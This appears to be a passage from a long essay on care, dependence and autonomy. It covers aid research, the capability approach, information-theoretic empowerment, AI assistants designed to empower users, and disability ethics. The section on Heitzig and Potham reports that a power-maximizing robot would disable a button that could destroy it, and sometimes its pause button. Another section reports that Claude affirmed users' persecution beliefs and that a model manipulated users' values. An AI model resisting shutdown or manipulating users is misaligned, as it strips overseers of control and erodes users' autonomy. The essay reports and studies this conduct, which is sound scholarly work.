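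Cash aid does not seem to make poor people idle. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed seven randomized trials of government cash programs in six developing countries and found no systematic sign that recipients worked less. Most of those programs set conditions, such as requiring families to send their children to school. A later trial in rural Kenya, by Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues (2023), gave cash without conditions. Adults in some villages got about 75 cents a day and were promised it for 12 years. In other villages, adults got the same amount for only two years, or the two-year total as a lump sum. After about two years, none of the three groups was working less overall, though many people had moved from wage labor into their own businesses. The lump sum and the 12-year promise both helped those businesses more than the two-year payments did.

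The pattern isn't universal. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and found that recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. That is a modest reduction, and some recipients may have had good reasons for working less.

These findings conflict with Ellerman's theory less than they first appear to. He worries about aid that people get because they are in need and lose when they recover. The Kenyan villagers kept their money however rich they became, so it gave them no reason to stay poor.

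### When the helper simply leaves

In January 2025, President Trump froze most American foreign aid. On March 10, after a six-week review, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of programs at the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The agency stopped running aid programs on July 1, and the State Department took over the remaining ones.

American officials had long talked about aid in terms similar to Lewis's. Mark Green, who ran USAID during Trump's first term, said the purpose of foreign assistance must be to end the need for it. Under his policy, the "Journey to Self-Reliance," USAID scored countries on their capacity and commitment to run their own development. When USAID closed, Rubio wrote that future aid would be "targeted and time limited" and would favor countries able and willing to help themselves.

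The best-known estimate of the consequences of the USAID cuts is by Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet*. They compared death rates in 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021 with the amount of USAID money each received per person. High funding was associated with 15% fewer deaths overall and 32% fewer among children under five. They projected that the cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million), including about 4.5 million young children.

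The projection assumes that the aid caused the lower death rates, that the cuts last until 2030, and that nobody fills the gap, and each assumption could be wrong. Countries that received more aid may have been improving for other reasons. The 83% figure counted programs rather than dollars, and some large health programs survived. Nigeria's lawmakers quickly added about $200 million to the health budget, although Britain, Germany and France were also cutting aid, which would widen the gap. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur (2025), at the Center for Global Development, instead combined American health spending with estimates of what it costs to save a life, and concluded that US aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement makes it likely that deep, lasting cuts would cause millions of deaths, even if 14 million is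 too high.

Actual deaths are much harder to count. Many of the affected countries register only a minority of deaths, and the household surveys that fill the gap take years. In December 2025, the Gates Foundation reported that deaths of children under five would rise that year from 4.6 million to 4.8 million, the first increase this century. This estimate fits the direction of the projections but is a weak test of them, because it also came from a model. Closed clinics and missing drugs can be observed sooner, but they don't show how many people died.

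Much of this aid paid for vaccines, malaria treatment and HIV drugs, the kind of direct help that even Ellerman accepts can work. Free HIV drugs don't give people a reason to become infected. Governments may well have let Washington pay for drugs they could have bought themselves, but that is a reason to transfer the cost with enough notice for someone else to take it on. Ellerman compares aid to insurance and treats giving no help at all as the "tough love" extreme. Like having no insurance, it removes the problem of weakened incentives but gives up all the benefits.

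A helper can leave on a set date without abandoning people. Graduation programs end on schedule, and about a third of the households in BRAC's program in Bangladesh were still below the threshold after receiving their cow. But BRAC designed its help around the end date, and researchers followed up with the households for 11 years. To tell whether a helper is leaving because the help has worked, we can ask whether it would have stayed if the help hadn't worked. USAID cancelled programs within the same few weeks in countries with very different abilities to take over, so it can't have chosen the date based on their readiness.

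This doesn't prove that the officials wished anyone harm. Rubio said openly that aid should serve American interests, and a government may put its own citizens first. But respect for the recipients' independence would have meant finding out, before the drugs stopped, who else could supply them. The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy*, published that September, came closer to fading. In it, the department promised to keep paying for essential drugs and frontline health workers at first, and to move the cost to recipient governments over several years. Kenya signed the first agreement under the strategy in December, more than ten months after the freeze.

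## How to measure whether help has left people more able to act

Researchers who followed families after graduation programs mostly measured income, assets and food. These are good measures of how a family lives, but less good measures of how much choice it has. The forty residents of the house would do very well in a survey of diet and health. To find out what they lack, we have to measure what people could do as well as what they do. Economists and philosophers have a method for this called the capability approach, and computer scientists have a formula called empowerment.

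### What people do and what they could do

The Indian economist Amartya Sen first set out the capability approach in a 1979 lecture. He thought economists judged people's lives by the wrong things, such as what they owned or how satisfied they felt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates his objection with a bicycle. Most people can get around on one, but someone without legs can't, even if she finds the bicycle delightful.

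Sen looked instead at *functionings*, the things a person actually is or does, such as being well fed or cycling to work. A *capability* is a real opportunity to be or do something one has reason to value. Whether a person can turn goods into functionings depends on "conversion factors" such as her body, society and surroundings (*The Capability Approach*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen put this into symbols. Let *X* be all the bundles of goods a person could get, and *x* the one she picks. The function *c* turns goods into their useful characteristics, as bread provides calories. *F* is the set of all the ways she is able to use those characteristics, and *f* is the one she picks. The resulting list of functionings is *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)), and her *capability set* is

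*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }.

*Q* contains every life she could lead by choosing among the goods available to her and the ways of using them. In his early work, Sen called this whole set a person's "capability," in the singular. Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) lists this usage as a common source of confusion. Most writers now speak of separate capabilities, such as literacy or health.

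Suppose a resident of the house can choose among three baskets of groceries and knows two ways of preparing any of them. She can make at most six different dinners. A fourth basket would raise that limit to eight, and a lesson in a third way of cooking would raise it to nine. Both enlarge *Q*, but only the lesson gives her a skill she keeps if the deliveries stop.

Sen's best-known example is a pair of people who eat equally little, one because of a famine and the other because of a religious fast. Their nourishment is the same, so weighing them wouldn't tell them apart, but only the fasting person's capability set includes eating well.

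Sen also separated well-being from agency. A person's well-being is how well her own life is going, while her agency concerns whatever goals she has reason to value, including ones that do her no good. He imagined eating a sandwich on a riverbank while someone drowns nearby. The chance to rescue the person gives him more freedom to achieve something he values, though the rescue would leave him cold and without his sandwich. The residents of the house have high well-being, but a resident who wanted to nurse a sick stranger in another town would lack the money, plan and experience of travel she needed.

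### Nussbaum's three kinds of capability

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the approach into a theory of what governments owe their citizens. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she distinguished three kinds of capability. *Basic capabilities* are the inborn capacities that make later development possible, such as a newborn's capacity for speech. *Internal capabilities* are developed skills and states of the person, such as being able to write a newspaper column. *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions for using them. A columnist in a dictatorship who can't safely criticize the president has the internal capability to do so but not the combined one.

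A helper can therefore fail a dependent in two ways. The paralyzed lawyer in the group home has the internal capability to run her day, but the management's rules stop her from using it. If the guardian of the house opened the doors and gave the residents money, they would have the outside conditions but not the skills.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them life, bodily health, affiliation, play, practical reason and control over one's environment. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. The residents are far above the minimum for health but probably below it for practical reason, which includes planning one's own life, and for control over their environment. An average across all ten could easily hide such shortfalls.

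For adults, Nussbaum's goal is capability, which people are free not to use, so a government should make sure that citizens can eat well but shouldn't stop them from fasting. But she thinks governments may require children to go to school and stay healthy, because a child usually has to practice something to be able to do it as an adult. On this view, we should judge a parent partly by the capabilities the child will have at 25, even if that means overruling the child at seven. Nussbaum applies the same list of capabilities to people with severe cognitive disabilities, which Kittay disputes.

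### When contentment is a poor guide

An *adaptive preference* is one that has shrunk to fit restricted options. Sen wrote about landless laborers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who stop wanting what they can't expect to get. They may sincerely tell a researcher that they are satisfied, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys alone. Sen does, however, count happiness as one valuable functioning among others.

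The residents of the house are a harder case than Sen's. An overworked servant may say that her health is fine, but a doctor can examine her and find that it isn't. A doctor would find the residents in excellent health. Only their capability set has shrunk, and a critic can't assume that they would want it to be larger, since a monk also has few options and is often right when he says he is content.

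The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster suggested a way to tell the cases apart in *Sour Grapes* (1983). If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives can't have shaped the want. We could apply this to the house by teaching some of the residents to cook and manage money, then giving them a few months to use those skills. If most of them then handed the work back to the guardian, their contentment would be much better evidence that the arrangement suits them.

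None of this refutes the hedonist, because the capability approach starts from the view that real options are worth having. It mainly helps people who already hold that view say what is missing.

### Telling assistance from paternalism

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to define when an AI system really assists someone. Within the person's freedom, *Q*, they identify the part, *Q\**, in which she stays above the minimum on every basic capability. They also distinguish her considered values from her passing preferences, and define her best available lives as those that no other life open to her outranks according to her considered values.

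An interaction is permissible only if it leaves her at least one life in *Q\** and, for each of her best lives, leaves her one at least as good by her own values. To count as assistance, it must also improve either her access to the basic capabilities or the best lives open to her. A smart speaker that lets her play music without reaching for her phone adds an option, but London and Heidari call this only a weak benefit for most people, because it hardly affects anything they care about.

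They accept that paternalism can be a form of assistance. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman, involves two friends on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls her off. This is justified because he knows where she wants to go, she has missed a fact that would change her choice, he has no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm is less bad for her than taking the wrong train. Pulling her off wouldn't be justified if he had broken her arm or had time to shout.

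AI products can fail this test even when the buyer means well. A son who worries about falls might install a monitoring system in his elderly father's home. If the father has thought about it and values his privacy more than his safety, the system serves the son's idea of a good life. If a drinker installs software to block her own late-night emails, the software passes because she chose the restriction while sober.

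London and Heidari call domination the antithesis of assistance. They define it as having enough power over someone to get her to do what you want, whatever her own values are. Pettit's definition is broader. He would say that a guardian that could control its wards but never did still dominates them, while London and Heidari probably would not.

The guardian of the house might break neither of London and Heidari's conditions. The first forbids taking away the last way of life above the minimum that a person has, but people born in the house may never have had one. The second relies on a person's own values, which the guardian has shaped for forty years. London and Heidari do say that their model applies to competent adults, holds a person's values fixed and covers one interaction at a time, so they didn't design it to judge an upbringing.

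### Empowerment in bits

Philosophers describe capability sets but rarely calculate their size. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a similar calculation for robots. Their quantity, *empowerment*, measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future situation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

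Let *A* be the agent's action and *S* the state it observes afterwards. The *mutual information* between them is

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*).

H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state before we know the action, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we do. The difference shows how much the action determines what happens. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways the agent could choose its actions:

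empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*).

Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does. It is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up in any of the states it can reach. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. An agent that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

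Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. On open floor it can reach five squares in one step, which gives 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach only two, which gives 1 bit.

Randomness lowers the number. A light switch that always works gives 1 bit, and one that does the wrong thing one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits. A switch that does the wrong thing half the time gives 0, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whichever way the switch is set. A switch that always does the opposite of what its label says also gives 1 bit.

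### With the helper and without

Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke faces ten yes-or-no choices each day, such as whether to bathe, go out or phone her sister. With her carer's help she can settle all ten however she likes, so she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible days, or 10 bits of empowerment. Alone she can settle only three, which leaves her 2³ = 8 possible days, or 3 bits. That is 1 in 128 of the days she could have with help.

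The 3 bits measure her self-sufficiency.

The 10 bits measure how far she can steer the help only if we calculate them using the carer's actual behaviour. If he decides the other seven matters himself, she still has only 3 bits when he is in the room, although the two of them together could reach all 1,024 days. Even if she has all 10 bits, she may still be unable to refuse or dismiss him. To test that, we would have to include who her carer is among the states and see whether her actions can change it. The measure also doesn't show what would happen if he decided tomorrow to stop taking instructions.

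Neither number measures self-direction. The farmhand who obeys his brother in everything might have 10 bits or more, because the formula counts what he could do, not why he does it. A very low number can still indicate that self-direction is limited, since a person can't act on her own judgement if her day turns out the same whatever she does.

To find out whether help has left someone more able to act, we have to measure their ability twice. The table compares two imaginary carers over a year.

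| | With help, at first | With help, a year later | Alone, at first | Alone, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer who helps her practice | 10 bits | 10 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Carer who does more and more for her | 10 bits | 12 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |

Anyone who looked only at her life with help would prefer the second carer. But the paralyzed lawyer's score without help will stay near zero however good her assistant is, so the useful score for her is the one with help, measured when she directs that help herself.

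### Assistants that try to empower people

Most attempts to build this idea into AI have measured how much people can do while they have help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reviews several. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues gave an assistant extra reward for raising a human's empowerment, so that it could help without guessing what the human wanted. As a simpler stand-in for empowerment, they measured the variety of final states the person could reach.

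*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea to language models that help people write code. Its training method, Empower, uses existing text and needs no human ratings. The assistant learns to fill in the predictable part of a program and stop where the next step is hard to predict, since the programmer probably has a decision to make there. Simulated programmers solved challenging problems nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one trained in the usual way to imitate examples. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it 78% of the time, although it made fewer suggestions. But nobody tested whether the programmers could do more on their own afterwards, so the results, like the Turkish students' practice scores, show only how well people worked with the tool.

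Empowering one person can disempower another. An assistant that clears a path for its user may put the obstacle in someone else's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts where an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the researchers told the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a study in which this harm to a bystander occurred in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments, so it isn't rare, at least in simulations.

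### Why the number of options isn't enough

Simply counting options gives a tenth brand of washing powder in a supermarket the same weight as the introduction of elections in a country. It can also miss real gains. Sen points out that wiping out malaria makes people freer to live as they want, even though they lose the "option" of living in a malarial area.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how a robot that maximizes a person's empowerment by counting her possible histories could leave her unable to reach any of her goals. In their example, she has three turns and four possible goals. The robot can block all four goals but leave her seven working switches that do nothing useful. She can flip one switch or none each turn, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Or the robot can disable the switches and let her reach any goal she likes. She can then reach one of the four goals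 on one of the three turns, or none at all, which makes only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so the robot leaves her the switches and blocks the goals.

This example was designed to make empowerment fail, but the two measures also ranked situations differently when the situations were generated at random. Across 50,000 of them, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on reaching goals was only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

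Sen thinks the people concerned should decide which options matter, through public discussion and democratic procedures. They can agree on some choices without agreeing on exactly how much each option matters. If four people think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health, all four will still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. Sen refuses to draw up a fixed list of options because he thinks it would leave no room for the values people may come to hold.

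Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities. She defends the list on philosophical grounds, leaves it open to revision, and lets each country fill in the details. The list includes being able to vote, under control over one's environment, but not being able to choose a tenth brand of washing powder.

Sen's answer shows more respect for people's judgement, but it works least well in the house. The residents might well decide that cooking and travel don't matter, because they have never done either. Nussbaum's list would identify the problem, but a philosopher, or whoever applies the list, would have to tell contented people that they lack something important. I think her answer is still better for dependents whose guardian has shaped their preferences, and less intrusive than it sounds. It doesn't require residents to cook, only to be able to, so that leaving it to someone else is a choice.

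### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that borrows from Sen. (Heitzig also helped write the paper with the useless switches, so that criticism of empowerment comes partly from the author of a rival measure.) For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*(*g*), roughly the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a reduction for delay. Her power is

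power = log₂ [ sum over all goals of *C*(*g*)² ].

If she can reach any of four goals with certainty, the squared probabilities sum to 4 and she has 2 bits. If she has only a 50% chance at each, they sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1 and she has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options more weight than unlikely ones. They recommend an exponent of 2, though others would work.

Because the estimates allow for human error, more choice isn't always better. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. With more than about 19 options on the menu, her mistakes take away more power than the extra choices add. A robot using the measure would therefore keep the menu short. If people give a mistaken order one time in ten, the robot would typically ask them to confirm once before acting.

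Heitzig and Potham also add up power across people in a way that protects the weakest, which bears on the bystander problem. With one setting of their formula, no gain to three others who started with the same amount can justify taking away a person's last bit of power.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test of autonomy-promoting care. It counts every goal equally, so voting and buying washing powder again have the same weight. The result then depends on who writes the list of goals. In one version, Heitzig and Potham avoid a list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the useless switches would count again.

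The measure also calculates what people can do with the robot present, so a robot that expected to work forever, like the parent who never leaves in Lizzeri and Siniscalchi's model, would gain little by enabling people to manage alone. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills, but offer this as an intuition. They suggest discouraging dependence by making the robot assume it might break down or turn against people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same measure, suggests the same fix.

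The robot also does not always leave people in control of its help. It would usually let them pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently reduce their power. In one simulation, where its help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100, it kept the pause button working if the chance of being paused at each step was below about one in eleven, and disabled the button if the chance was higher.

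### What chatbots do now

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests six behaviors in AI assistants, including whether they ask clarifying questions, leave important decisions to the user and encourage learning. Language models wrote the simulated users' messages and graded the replies. The assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a single overall score would be misleading. Developers have since replaced the models tested. The benchmark also grades only what an assistant writes, without checking what happens to the person who reads it.

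In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort what users believed, how they judged things or what they did. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was much more common when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

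Even a rate of one in a thousand can mean a great many conversations when a product is this widely used. The rate also rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse while its customers grew more satisfied. However, Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for disempowerment, and couldn't follow people afterwards to see whether they had become less able to run their lives.

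*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude's character, says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it. If the person has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should help her do that. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

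This is a statement of what Anthropic wants, not evidence of how Claude behaves. The standard is close to London and Heidari's because both put a person's considered values ahead of her passing preferences. It doesn't require Claude to make everyone self-sufficient, which seems right, since few people want to learn to do everything they ask for help with. But it works best for people who have known another way of doing things. A programmer who learned to code before chatbots existed can judge whether he misses doing it himself, while a student who has always had a chatbot has much less basis for comparison.

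## Dependents who will never be independent

Sesha Kittay can't go without her carers for a month to find out what she can do alone, as a student can with a chatbot. She has mild cerebral palsy, a severe intellectual disability and a seizure disorder, and she can't talk, read or walk without help. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), her mother, the American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, describes Sesha at 40 as still able to grow and develop, but says her total dependence will not change much. Sesha loves music, baths, good food and company. An article in The New York Review of Books describes her swaying to music and hugging her parents.

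Her family plainly love her, but they can't work toward the day when she no longer needs them. It is probably true that they would want her to manage alone if she could, and that the claim about benevolence concerns only what guardians want, but such a wish doesn't tell anyone how to look after her from day to day.

Trying to promote autonomy can even make the care worse. *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care* recounts a story Kittay told Potma about a day when Peggy, Sesha's longtime carer, was trying to get Sesha to do exercises a therapist had recommended. Sesha paid no attention. Peggy eventually followed her eyes and saw that she was watching a leaf fall. The exercises may well have been good for Sesha, but Peggy had to stop training her for a moment to notice what she was doing.

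### Kittay's case against independence

Kittay objects to treating independence as the route to a dignified life. She argues that nobody is independent for long, because everyone starts life helpless and most people are helpless again when they are ill or old. Disability activists sometimes call people without disabilities "temporarily abled." Kittay quotes the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis and needed help to cross a room. He said the disease was the best thing that had ever happened to him, because it taught him to trust people.

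Kittay also worries that prizing independence leaves some people out. Antidiscrimination laws and ramps can help a paralyzed lawyer earn a living, but they can't make Sesha self-supporting. If dignity requires independence, Sesha can't have much dignity. Kittay thinks the ability to give and receive care is as much a source of dignity as the ability to reason. And if we admire the lawyer for running her own life, we may overlook the assistant who washes and dresses her, and treat the assistant as a mere instrument of the lawyer's independence.

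Everyone depends on others, but that doesn't show that all dependence is harmless. Most of us depend on farmers but can buy our bread elsewhere, whereas Sesha can't change carers, and Kittay herself stresses how much power carers have over the most intimate parts of a person's life. Kittay's point about who gets left out is much harder to answer. If self-sufficiency is the aim of all good care, then either nobody can care well for Sesha or the best care for her aims at something she can't have.

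### Does care need the other person's acceptance?

Kittay's standard is the *completion* of care. A carer's actions count as care, in her full sense of the word, only when the person they are for takes them up as care. Seton Bennett (2023) explains in *Degrees of Care* that Kittay borrows Gilbert Ryle's distinction between words for tasks, such as "treat," and words for achievements, such as "cure." A doctor can treat a patient who then dies, but she can't have cured him. For Kittay, "care" is an achievement word like "cure." In her example, someone who waters a plant with a clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar has not cared for the plant, even though he meant well.

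An unconscious patient's body can take up care on the patient's behalf, but a conscious person has to endorse it in some way, perhaps only later. Parents often tell themselves that their children will thank them later, and Kittay says that if the children never do, what the parents did may not have been care. She hopes this standard will keep care from becoming paternalistic, because a carer who needs the other person's acceptance has to find out what that person wants.

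Seton Bennett thinks the standard is too strict. A patient in a coma can recover from pneumonia without knowing that anyone treated it, so even curing doesn't require recognition. And if care either succeeds or doesn't count, we can't say that one of two carers who fell short did better than the other. People also pretend to appreciate care to spare a carer's feelings, so their acceptance can be misleading.

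Kevin Mintz and David Wasserman, who reviewed Kittay's 2019 book *Learning from My Daughter*, read her as asking people who receive care to include the carer as a participant in all their interactions with others. They think this is the wrong model for paid care. Suppose a disabled lawyer's assistant drives her to dinner with an old friend and cuts up her food. She owes him good pay, reasonable hours and politeness, but it's hard to see why she should have to include him in the conversation. Many disabled adults would feel less free at a dinner where they had to include the assistant than at one where he simply helped.

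Engster (2026) makes the most direct attack in *Does Care Need Completing?*, arguing that completion neither reliably separates good care from bad nor gives people much protection against paternalistic abuse. Two of our earlier cases show how this could happen. Mrs Fidget's care fails the completion standard because her family begged her to stop. But the residents of the house accept everything their guardian does, so their care counts as complete. A guardian who can shape what people want can also get their endorsement. Conversely, a confused man may fight the nurse who cleans his infected wound every day and never thank her, yet she may be caring for him very well.

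Engster prefers an objective standard that he takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall and supplements with attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. According to Chambers, in *Welfare and Rational Care by Stephen Darwall*, Darwall holds that a person's welfare is what someone who cares for her should rationally want for her, whereas the standard view equates welfare with self-interest as the person sees it. Darwall's theory therefore gives a critic of the house an argument even if its residents are content.

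But Darwall's theory can't tell us by itself whether a benevolent guardian promotes autonomy. We defined benevolence as wanting another's good, and Darwall defines a person's good as what a caring person should want for her. These definitions are circular unless we already know what a caring person should want. The hedonist will say that a caring person should want only happiness for Sesha, and Dewey will say that a caring person should want more for her.

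### Four dependents and four theories

Some of this disagreement arises because writers have different dependents in mind. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* (Van der Weele, 2021) finds that theorists of care mostly generalize from one of four kinds of dependent.

| Dependent | How theorists see the dependence | What they conclude about care | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
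| Infant | Natural, universal and temporary | It is good, and helps the child outgrow dependence | People who never outgrow it |
| Physically disabled person | Imposed by other people and institutions | It can take away control | People who can't direct their own help, and the carers |
| Profoundly intellectually disabled person | Total and permanent | It is a duty that society must share | The dependent's own power to act or resist |
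| Refugee | Dependence on strangers and institutions, made worse by politics | It can save or harm | How to tell good personal care from bad |

Lewis and Fromm generalize from children, which is why they can say that love works toward separation, while Kittay generalizes from Sesha. The philosopher Judith Butler, whose work is the main source of the refugee case, considers someone whose shelter and safety depend on people they will never meet. One carer's loving attitude won't do much for a woman waiting in a camp for a government to process her papers.

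Van der Weele adds that a person's view of care can also influence which example they choose. Someone who already distrusts care may pick the one that makes it look oppressive. So we can't choose a favorite dependent to settle whether good carers make themselves unnecessary, and a general claim about benevolence should fit all four.

### Independence as control over help

The disability movement's answer, that independence means making one's own decisions, fits the paralyzed lawyer very well. Ed Roberts, who was paralyzed by polio and needed an iron lung, helped found the independent living movement in California. According to the State of Minnesota's *Power concedes nothing without a demand*, he refused to live a segregated life and demanded the right to make his own decisions. Judy Heumann, another founder, defined independence in the same way, much as the UN committee did decades later.

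The independent living movement defines success differently from traditional rehabilitation. According to the American advocacy group NCIL, traditional rehabilitation puts professionals in charge and aims for as much self-care as possible. The independent living movement wants the disabled person to be in charge, and it regards the services themselves as one possible cause of dependence. In 1979, the researcher Gerben DeJong argued that someone who dresses in 15 minutes with help and then goes to work is more independent than someone who takes two hours to dress alone and then stays home.

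Heumann's definition still depends on making decisions, which Kittay thinks Sesha mostly can't do. Sesha couldn't interview an assistant or dismiss one who was rude to her. But she can turn away from an exercise and look at a leaf, and a carer can treat that as a decision or ignore it.

### Can support replace guardianship?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) is meant to give people who find decisions difficult control over their own lives. It grants disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which includes the power to make legally recognized decisions, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. It also requires governments to provide any support people need to exercise that capacity.

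In *supported decision-making*, a person makes her own decisions with help from people she trusts, whereas under traditional guardianship a court appoints someone to decide for her. Suppose a man with Down syndrome is thinking about leaving his parents' home. His sister might visit two apartments with him, explain the rent in terms of his weekly wages, and help him tell the landlord what he wants. If he chooses the smaller apartment because it is near a swimming pool, his choice stands even if she would have picked the other one.

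In its first general comment on the convention, in 2014, the UN committee went further and said governments must abolish systems that let a guardian decide in a person's "best interests." It said that offering support alongside guardianship was not enough. ESCWA, a UN regional commission, likewise says there should be no exception for sensitive or difficult decisions. When supporters can't find out what someone wants even after a serious effort, the committee tells them to follow the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences.

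Many governments disagree. When Australia and Canada joined the convention, both declared that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances, with safeguards. In 2015 the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's reading could deprive people with severe mental illness of treatment they need. The committee's supporters reply that courts have removed people's rights far too easily, often for life, and that any exception will grow.

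For most people with intellectual disabilities, the committee's approach seems clearly better than full guardianship, because it responds to difficulty with more help instead of taking away their power to decide. It is less convincing for Sesha. Her carers can interpret her wishes about baths and music quite well, but if she needed a risky heart operation, nothing she had ever done would show whether she wanted it. Someone would have to decide for her, even if the decision were called an interpretation of her wishes. Peru, which largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, still lets judges appoint a supporter for someone who can't make their wishes known.

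Supporters also influence the decisions they help with. *Care and choice architecture*, a study of relatives who support adults with intellectual disabilities, uses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on how the presentation of options affects what people choose. A mother who holds up two shirts lets her son choose, but only between the two she picked. Narrowing the options is sometimes the only way to make a choice manageable, but supporters can also use it to get the answer they want. Human Rights Watch (2017) warned that disabled people may seem to be "deciding" to live in institutions when they have no meaningful alternative.

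### When the dependent is losing abilities

People with dementia have often run their own lives for decades, so a carer can consider the wishes they had before the illness as well as those they have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* treats the earlier self's authority over the later one as a separate problem from lifelong disability.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and carried mystery novels around, though she seemed to skip between pages at random. Dworkin asked whether her doctors should let her die of pneumonia if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia.

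Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life goes well by her own convictions. He believed that someone with advanced dementia could no longer form convictions about her life as a whole, so the convictions Margo held earlier still governed. Treating the pneumonia would let her go on enjoying herself but override her autonomy.

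Jaworska argued, in reply to Dworkin, that many people with dementia keep the capacity to value. On her view, their carers should find out what they value now and help them pursue it in ways they no longer can alone. If a retired scientist still cares about contributing to research, his carers might help him take part in a study and explain it to him again each morning. They can help him direct his life even as he becomes less self-sufficient.

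Jaworska's answer is the better guide for everyday decisions, but it doesn't remove Dworkin's problem, since a patient may value a present life that her earlier self rejected. A guardian who wants Margo to direct her own life still has to choose between her earlier wishes, which she formed before she had tried living this way, and her present ones, which she holds without remembering her earlier life.

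### Dogs, and whether to make them persons

Domesticated animals also stay dependent for life. Philosophers often compare them with severely disabled people, though critics find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive, according to the Stanford entry. Dogs are a useful example here because people deliberately bred them to live with humans, not because of that comparison.

The American legal scholar Gary Francione thinks keeping pets is wrong, however kindly people treat them. In his view, breeding has produced animals that depend on us for everything and are always vulnerable in a human world they don't understand. He wants people to look after the dogs that already exist but stop breeding more. The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagree. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they borrow from disability theory the idea of *dependent agency*, in which someone acts on their own preferences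 with help from people who know them well. A dog that pulls toward the river instead of the park is showing its owner where it wants to go, and the owner can follow. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be our fellow citizens, and that there is nothing undignified about depending on others.

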